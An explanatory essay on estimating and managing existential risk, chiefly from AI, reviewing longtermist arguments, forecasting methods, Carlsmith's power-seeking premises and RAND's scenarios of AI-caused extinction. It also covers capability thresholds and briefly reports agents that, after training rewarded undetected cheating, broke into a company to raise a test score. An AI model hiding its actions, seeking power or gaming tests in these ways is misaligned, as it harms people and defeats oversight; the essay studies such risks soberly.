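Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option. But whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it favours such gambles whenever the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection that their reasoning is fanatical as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

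They have two replies, one of which draws on work by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who showed that it is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something just as strange. For example, most people would swap the certainty of saving a thousand lives for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. They might then keep making swaps in which the chance falls by a hundredth and the prize grows a thousandfold. After about 2,750 swaps, the chance is down to one in a trillion. Anyone who prefers the original thousand lives to this gamble must, if their preferences are consistent, have refused a swap at some point. There, no prize, however large, would have made up for a very slightly lower chance. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, concludes that "perhaps we should be fanatical on balance".

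Their other reply is that the probabilities aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that the chance of $1 billion in spending preventing an AI catastrophe is ten times that. They concede that this reply works less well for individuals. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and it is hard to find everyday decisions that depend on so small a chance.

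The helmet comparison seems weaker than its proponents suggest. Millions of people cycle, so helmets reliably save lives and researchers can count them. A single attempt to save humanity has no such record, and if it makes no difference, there is no larger group in which the benefit will show up. Nothing in everyday life resembles Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ either. The larger estimates of the future also depend on the small chance that humanity will spread across the galaxy. The estimate of 10¹⁴ lives doesn't, so it is easier to defend against the charge of fanaticism, but the case for it rests on AI alone.

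### Cluelessness

People also need some idea of what their acts will lead to. A driver who sets out for one shop instead of another delays a few other people, which can affect when they conceive children and therefore which children they have. Over the centuries, those children's descendants will do far more good and harm than the shopping did, and nobody can predict whether the good will outweigh the harm. Greaves and MacAskill answer that effects like these cancel out when people compare expected values, because the driver has no reason to expect better long-term effects from one trip than from the other. But AI safety research is meant to have a particular effect, and they think it would be too pessimistic to say that the research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

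A harder version of the problem is that people today may be overlooking a way to improve the distant future as important as speeding up the growth of science was in the Middle Ages. People then who wanted to improve the distant future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Speeding up science would probably have done far more good, but it would not have occurred to them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it is still rational to act on the best information available, while setting aside some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. People who don't know what to fund can also pay for research, or save the money for someone who knows more. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to be spent over two centuries, and by 1990 the Boston fund had grown to almost $5 million.

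These replies show that ignorance needn't prevent action, but they don't settle whether a given act helps or harms. For example, it is hard to say whether Anthropic has lowered or raised the risk by building the technology it warns about. If it has raised the risk, a vast future makes the mistake proportionately worse.

Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary. They describe a sceptic who expects 10¹⁴ future lives, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 per cent, and thinks $1 billion would reduce that chance by 0.001 per cent of itself. On these estimates, spending $100 on AI safety saves an expected 0.001 lives, fewer than spending it on bednets. They call this combination of estimates unreasonable, but admit that others dispute this.

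### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the moral premises but disputes the calculations. He assumes that additional good lives make the world better and judges acts by their consequences. For simplicity, he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk over all of time with the risk in one period. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a change in cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe happens at any point in a billion years. People alive today can mostly affect only the risk in their own century or the next few. If the risk is the same in every century, call it r, then the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years is ten million centuries, so for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, r must satisfy

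(1 − r)ᴺ = 10⁻⁸, where N = 10⁷

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives r ≈ 18.4 ÷ 10⁷, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁶, so the risk must be below about two in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, which is slightly off.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. The seemingly minute reduction would therefore require humanity to become far safer than it is now and stay that way for ten million centuries. A few careless generations could prevent this, because if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations must run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

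The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers that a given measure leaves in place. Curing one disease adds few years to a patient's life if several others are about to kill them. At a steady risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries. For Bostrom's world of a billion lives per century, Thorstad's formula then gives a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk a value of 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.2, or 50 lives, instead of a hundred million.

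Thorstad tests this on a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. In one of their models, this costs $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. With a 20 per cent background risk, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 for each year of life saved.

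People who give very high estimates of existential risk may therefore be weakening their own case, because if humanity were saved, it would probably die of something else before long. They avoid this problem if risk will soon fall and stay low, which is the time of perils hypothesis. Even a 1 per cent chance that risk nearly vanishes after this century makes Bostrom's reduction in risk worth about a million lives again. Thorstad has shown that the astronomical values depend on a claim about later centuries that Bostrom's calculation leaves out, though he has not shown that they are wrong.

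The third mistake is to confuse how many people a place could support with how many will live there. The world could feed more children than people choose to have. Women had more than five children each on average in 1965, and now have about 2.3. One projection that Thorstad cites has at most 20 to 30 billion people still to be born if current trends continue. A 10⁻⁸ chance of saving 30 billion lives saves 300 lives in expectation. Birth rates might recover, but how populations grow matters even if people settle space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people spread from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34 per cent per century. When Thorstad gives settlers a thousand years to fill each planet before they move on, the risk has to be below 0.145 per cent per century.

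Thorstad thinks these omissions raise the problem of cluelessness again. If earlier calculations left out at least three important factors, they probably left out others that nobody has noticed. His own models probably do too, so there is reason to be cautious about the corrected figures as well.

### A case for people alive today

People can want to avoid dying in a pandemic without having a view about the next billion years. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for democratic governments. It would justify paying scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not accept this. They therefore use standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies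 already apply to road safety and pollution. Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least five billion people.

1. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all of these is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent risk for the century and about 1.85 per cent for the next decade.
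2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one this decade. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. They propose a ten-year programme of vaccine research, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
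4. That lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation. Such figures come from what people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, then together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The total benefit is $1.27 trillion.
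6. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion, so the programme pays for itself even if future generations are given no weight. A discount rate of 7 per cent would remove nearly all the value in Bostrom's calculation, but it reduces the value here only a little because the benefits come within a decade.

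The least certain input is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world that fit the present evidence, and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This thought experiment makes the assumption sound modest, but it isn't evidence. If the true figure were below about 0.08, the programme would cost more than it was worth to Americans now alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic, in which case the benefits are more than five times the costs. AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk, but at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs.

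The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also use cost-benefit analysis to limit what governments should spend. They would have governments fund whatever passes the test, and add only what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern for the future. If Americans were willing to give $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on refuges where a few survivors might rebuild civilisation. Longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, and one survey suggests they might succeed. The share of people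 who thought extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 per cent when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. But Shulman and Thornley say that longtermists should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

They claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. The best measures would pass the test anyway, and each further measure would have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escaped virus ends civilisation, a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

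This is plausible for viruses, where good monitoring is fairly cheap, but it may not hold for AI. If the only effective safeguard were a long slowdown that deprived people alive today of new medicines, they might reasonably prefer to take some of the risk. Under Shulman and Thornley's rule, the government would have to respect that choice, even if a strong longtermist would accept almost any delay.

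## How are the chances of a catastrophe without precedent estimated?

Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, while Shulman and Thornley used Ord's figure of 10 per cent. Nobody had measured either number, yet a hundredfold difference can determine whether a safety programme is worth its cost. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that researchers and commissions repeatedly called the risk of human extinction high, although none of their estimates came from a rigorous method.

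Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted them by method. Using their own informal judgement, they rated each method on how well it uses scarce evidence and handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could apply it, and whether policymakers could use the results.

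| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
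| Structured group forecasting | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The most rigorous methods are also the hardest to apply, as Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued in a reply in the journal *Futures*. Beard and colleagues, answering Baum, agreed that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but said the field could easily improve on both.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

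Scientists can count past asteroid impacts, but for catastrophes that have never happened, they often fit a curve to smaller events and extend it to larger ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for biological attacks, assuming a power law, under which attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold.

The result depends heavily on how much rarer attacks become with each tenfold increase in deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks killing a million people happen once a decade. An attack that kills a billion is three tenfold increases larger. If attacks become three times rarer with each increase, one that size happens about every 270 years, but if they become ten times rarer, it happens every 10,000 years. Data from a handful of small attacks may not be enough to determine which factor is right, and can't establish whether the same pattern holds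 for an attack a thousand times larger.

The conditions that produced the data can also change. Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim, who argues that air travel, megacities and factory farms may make pandemics more likely than history suggests. They also cite the virologist Ron Fouchier, who says that estimates of laboratory accidents should account for improvements in safety standards. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared two estimates of the probability of extreme magnetic storms and could conclude only that it was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

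### What survivors cannot see

Extinction poses a special problem for these estimates because nobody would be left to record it. Imagine 1,024 inhabited planets, each with an even chance of losing all its life every hundred million years. After a billion years, about one would still be inhabited. Its inhabitants would find no such disaster in their past. The same would be true on a planet where the disaster was impossible, so they couldn't tell from their record which kind of planet they lived on. Researchers call this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow".

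Some philosophers would dispute that conclusion. If the universe also held 1,024 safe planets, nearly all the survivors would live on those, so a survivor might reasonably guess that their own planet was safe. Philosophers have not settled whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way. The shadow only covers events that would have left no observers, so humans can count ordinary earthquakes and epidemics without this difficulty.

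Researchers can sometimes get around this problem. The Moon, for example, preserves craters whether or not anyone on Earth survives to look at them. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to estimate how often a cosmic accident might destroy a planet. If such accidents were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before an accident had time to happen. The Earth formed fairly late, so they inferred that these accidents happen to a given planet less than about once in a billion years. The method works only for hazards that have existed throughout cosmic history, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from engineered viruses or AI.

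Near misses are another source of evidence. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of seeing none in a century is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent, so an analyst who counts only impacts will probably put the risk too low. Counting asteroids that passed close by would help correct the estimate. Researchers have used false alarms and crises in the same way to study nuclear war, although it is harder to measure how close a crisis came to war than how close an asteroid came to the Earth.

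The "doomsday argument" is an attempt to estimate how long humanity will last using only the observer's position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in that sequence, there is a 95 per cent chance that they are not among the first 5 per cent. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so by this reasoning the total will probably stay below 2.3 trillion. But different versions give very different results. One yields less than a 2.5 per cent chance that humanity dies out within the next 5,100 years, and another a 20 per cent chance that it dies out within the next century. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low on every criterion except accessibility, and would use them at most as a starting point before looking at evidence.

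### Models and fault trees

Where scientists understand the physical system, they can adapt an existing model of it. Climate researchers have estimated the chance of catastrophic warming using the models behind the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Beard and colleagues rate this approach highly when specialists do it well. However, researchers designed these models mainly for moderate outcomes, and people disagree about whether an extreme result is a warning or a sign that the model has failed.

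Toy models are much simpler. Researchers divide an unprecedented event into steps for which there are records, then multiply the probabilities. For example, an altered influenza virus could start a pandemic if a laboratory worker caught it and containment then failed. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same model as Fouchier to estimate this risk, but their result differed from his by a factor of more than ten million.

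Fault trees, which engineers developed for safety work, allow for several routes to the same disaster. The analyst starts with the failure and works backwards. If two things must both go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and if either would be enough, the probabilities roughly add. For example, a country might launch nuclear missiles by mistake only if a sensor raises a false alarm and an officer fails to notice the error. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent a year and the chance that the officer misses it is 1 per cent, the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 per cent a year.

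This calculation assumes the two failures are independent. If a single software fault could both cause the alarm and disable the officer's means of checking it, and such a fault appeared one year in a hundred, the risk would be at least 1 per cent. Bayesian networks account for such connections by giving each event a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. The analyst must then supply far more numbers, many of which are guesses when evidence is sparse. Beard and colleagues found no one who had applied Bayesian networks directly to existential risk by 2020.

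### Six premises about AI

Most arguments about AI are informal chains of this kind. The best known comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates it as six claims about the period up to 2070, shortened below. Carlsmith's 2021 report gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The columns on either side of his estimates are invented, to show how the result changes when someone is somewhat more sceptical or more worried at every step.

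| Premise | More sceptical | Carlsmith (2021) | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 40% | 65% | 85% |
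| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.3%** | **5%** | **31%** |

None of the answers, sceptical or worried, looks extreme, but one product is about 100 times the other. It is therefore hard to learn much from the final figure unless the person giving it also shows the numbers they multiplied.

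People are reluctant to call anything 99 per cent likely, so adding premises to a chain tends to lower the final probability, even if the extra premises are nearly certain once the others hold. Ten premises at 80 per cent each multiply to 11 per cent. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish AI that pursues its own goals from AI that people misuse or that causes an accident, for instance by helping someone to make a pathogen. An estimate of the total risk would have to include both.

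Thorstad disputes the premise about seeking power. Its defenders usually argue that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will want it. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if agents want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds no good argument that developers will build such agents. If his objection lowered the probability of the fourth premise from 65 to 5 per cent, Carlsmith's total would fall to 0.4 per cent.

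Part of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no. But a model's answer is a poor guide to what it will do as an agent with a task to finish. A Breakthrough Journal essay that is itself sceptical of AI doom attributes the July 2026 hacking incident to training that rewarded undetected cheating. The agents then used the same tactics on tasks they could not solve honestly. The faults Thorstad associates with simple game-playing programs therefore also occur in advanced language models. Still, the agents broke into a company to raise a test score, which is far from seeking control of the world.

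The philosopher John Hawthorne and two co-authors approach the question by listing ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone who gives each of these an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, puts the risk at one in sixteen. Getting below one in a thousand would take about 82 per cent confidence in each of the four. Low estimates therefore need support too, though someone who is nearly certain of one safeguard does not need the other three.

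### Ord's estimates and the expert surveys

Forty-five per cent of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are the most widely quoted estimates based on one person's judgement. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. AI contributes one in ten and engineered pandemics one in 30, while all natural dangers together come to about one in 10,000. He has explained the AI figure as a 50 per cent chance that something more intelligent than humanity arrives this century, combined with a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

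Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from AI anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. His total of one in six assumes that people will respond to the danger. If they carried on as usual, he would put it at about one in three. Beard and colleagues generally read risk estimates as assuming business as usual, so Ord's one in six may not be comparable with other authors' figures.

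Asking many people can cancel out individual errors, but only if those errors are independent. AI researchers' errors may not be, because they read the same papers and often work in the same few cities. Survey results can also depend on the order of calculation. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 2 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 20, 1 and 90 per cent respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 10 per cent. If each expert's figures are multiplied first, the median is 1.8 per cent.

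In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For a question about such an outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, and the wording evidently influenced the answers.

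It is also unclear what the respondents were imagining. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the debate moved between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk without saying whether they meant different things. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase used by Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and asked what could be similarly bad. Permanent domination by machines is one answer, but its probability might be very different from that of human extinction.

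Benthall points out that people who train language models have to answer questions outside their field when they are surveyed about the risk of an AI catastrophe. If AI kills people by helping someone design a virus, for example, the direct hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus is possible, and how far it would spread, are questions for virologists and epidemiologists.

### The persuasion tournament

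Structured forecasting is meant to improve people's judgements before combining them. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. The Good Judgment Project instead looked for "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and found that they forecast more accurately than intelligence professionals. Their advantage shrank for questions more than a year ahead, which is a serious limitation for forecasts that extend to 2100.

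An interviewer can also help experts think about events they dismiss. When Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, many disputed that it could happen. He challenged them to say what made it impossible and asked what properties such a disease would need. All but one then accepted the possibility, and they reached reasonable agreement. His questions may have corrected a failure of imagination, but an interviewer who argues with experts may also move them towards the answer he expects.

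The largest attempt to combine these ideas was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, 169 people took part from June to October 2022, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast in four stages, first alone and later in teams that had to explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another.

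The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The groups were proportionally closer on the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, which experts put at 20 per cent and superforecasters at 9 per cent. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely brought the two groups' estimates closer together.

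People could explain this difference in opposite ways. Experts know more about their subject, but they may have chosen to study extinction because they already thought it likely. Superforecasters have a good record, but they earned it by forecasting elections and conflicts, where assuming that little will change usually works.

In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. On average, superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that leading systems reached that standard that year.

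This is a reason to raise any estimate that was low because its author expected AI to develop slowly. It is much weaker evidence about what powerful AI will do once it exists. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and a person's view of the long-term risk, so the results didn't show which group's estimate was better.

Other research suggests why more discussion may not settle the matter. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and compared thousands of pairs of opposing conclusions about existential risk. The disagreements came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy broadly agree about what AI can do now, and neither would accept extinction, but they disagree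 about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding is consistent with the tournament, whose participants could share every available fact and still imagine different futures.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

A RAND team led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer avoided probabilities. Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

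They examined three means.

1. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs.
2. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach complete lethality. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
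3. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, such as the poles. But industry can also make far more potent greenhouse gases, and a few hundred megatons of these would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team therefore could not rule out extinction. They concluded that an AI would need to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all these capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Some coverage treated the study as a finding about likelihood. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI was "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own, but a study of what is possible cannot show how likely it is.

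An essay in *Breakthrough Journal* argues that the scenarios are inconsistent, since it is unclear why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could not also make more warheads. The essay also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that killed billions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. This is a fair complaint about the study as a guide to AI safety in general, but it doesn't show that the pathogen or greenhouse gas scenarios are impossible.

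The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the issue, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why a more intelligent system should limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered. The group argues that an AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

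The Dutch example shows that a small amount of violence can produce surrender, but the Netherlands was free again within five years because others defeated the occupier. The observatory's argument requires control that nobody can ever reverse, and the observatory offers little evidence for that. Still, by Bostrom's definition, permanent loss of control might be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived, though RAND tested a narrower claim.

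The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, also uses scenarios without probabilities. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress by 2030 slows or stops, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up research on itself. A government can check whether its plans would work in each case. For instance, an agency that needs two years to approve a safety rule may manage well if progress slows and badly if it accelerates. But a government cannot determine from the scenarios alone how much to spend on preparing for each, and officials who must divide a budget may assign rough probabilities without saying so. Some companies and governments instead use capability thresholds and apply safeguards once a model can do something dangerous.

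### Should anyone state a number?

People in the field call a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists reported such claims with remarkably little interest in where they came from, assuming that the people who build the technology must know best. He thinks critics should challenge the way the industry frames the debate instead of arguing over the numbers.

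The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about losing control of a superintelligent machine from past accidents or the Industrial Revolution, so they have no suitable record from which to infer the odds. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and one researcher's unverifiable belief is not enough.

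Beard and colleagues reply, in effect, that people cannot avoid comparing risks. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may help to prevent a pandemic or accidentally start one, and anyone deciding whether to allow the work has to judge which is more likely, even if they refuse to give a number. Suppose a government would pay $10 trillion to avoid a catastrophe that was sure to happen, but turns down a $1 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme would break even at a risk of 0.1 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.001 × $10 trillion is $1 billion. If the officials accept the other figures and care only about cost, they have treated the risk as lower than 0.1 per cent, and nobody can challenge that estimate if they never state it.

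This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, but the officials only need to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.1 per cent, not whether it is 3 or 12 per cent. A doctoral researcher commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends starting by working out which probabilities would change a particular decision. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities. An expert could say, for example, which observation would change their mind.

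A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it might both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but only the first has good reason to keep that estimate after ten heads in a row. The IPCC therefore reports likelihood and confidence separately. Hubinger's estimate would sound quite different if he called it "more than 10 per cent, with low confidence" and listed the steps behind it. Beard and colleagues think researchers often leave out such details to protect their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes an estimate seem less credible and showing the reasoning makes mistakes easier to find.

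How precise an estimate needs to be depends on its use. Estimates from 0.4 to more than 10 per cent are all high enough to justify research, monitoring and better security, if these measures work. They give much less support to a restriction that would be worthwhile at 10 per cent but harmful at 0.4. Anyone who proposes such a restriction needs evidence about particular steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as whether developers can contain their agents. Averaging more opinions about the overall probability will not provide that evidence.

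## How is extreme AI risk managed when no probability is agreed?

Most of the rules that AI companies work under depend on what a model can do rather than on how likely a catastrophe is. If a model can give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, for example, its developer has to add safeguards before releasing it, whether the people in charge put the chance of disaster at 0.1 or 10 per cent. A stated level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions is called a capability threshold.

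Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these measures are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some into law. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A threshold is a compromise between the two, because a company decides in advance what it will do but acts only once there is evidence that a model has become dangerous.

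### From a feared harm to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, follows a chain of reasoning that other developers also use. Its rules on biological weapons illustrate this reasoning.

1. **Name a harm.** OpenAI plans for "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Terrorists who released a known pathogen might cause it.
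2. **Choose a capability that would enable the harm.** Here it is the ability to help a "novice", someone with only basic technical training, to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered.
3. **Test for the capability.** Specialists wrote tests covering five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around its refusals.
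4. **Attach safeguards to the threshold.** At the level OpenAI calls "High", a model could make existing dangers significantly worse, and the company must have safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", it could create a new kind of danger with no precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

OpenAI applies the same chain to cyberattacks and to AI that improves itself. A model would reach Critical for self-improvement if, for instance, it let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI worries that new abilities would then appear faster than its staff could find and contain the dangers, including losing control of the model.

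Testing what a model can do avoids multiplying the probabilities of several premises, which makes estimates of AI catastrophe unstable. Two people whose estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree on whether a model broke into a computer during a test.

But they would still have to make some of the judgements they disagree about, such as which abilities are dangerous enough to need a threshold and how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no figure for the risk that may remain. Suppose malicious users make 10,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent let 100 through, while safeguards that stop 99.9 per cent let ten through. Whether either result is sufficient depends on how much harm a successful attempt is likely to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness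 Framework*, a review, criticises the company for not stating the level of assurance it wants, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

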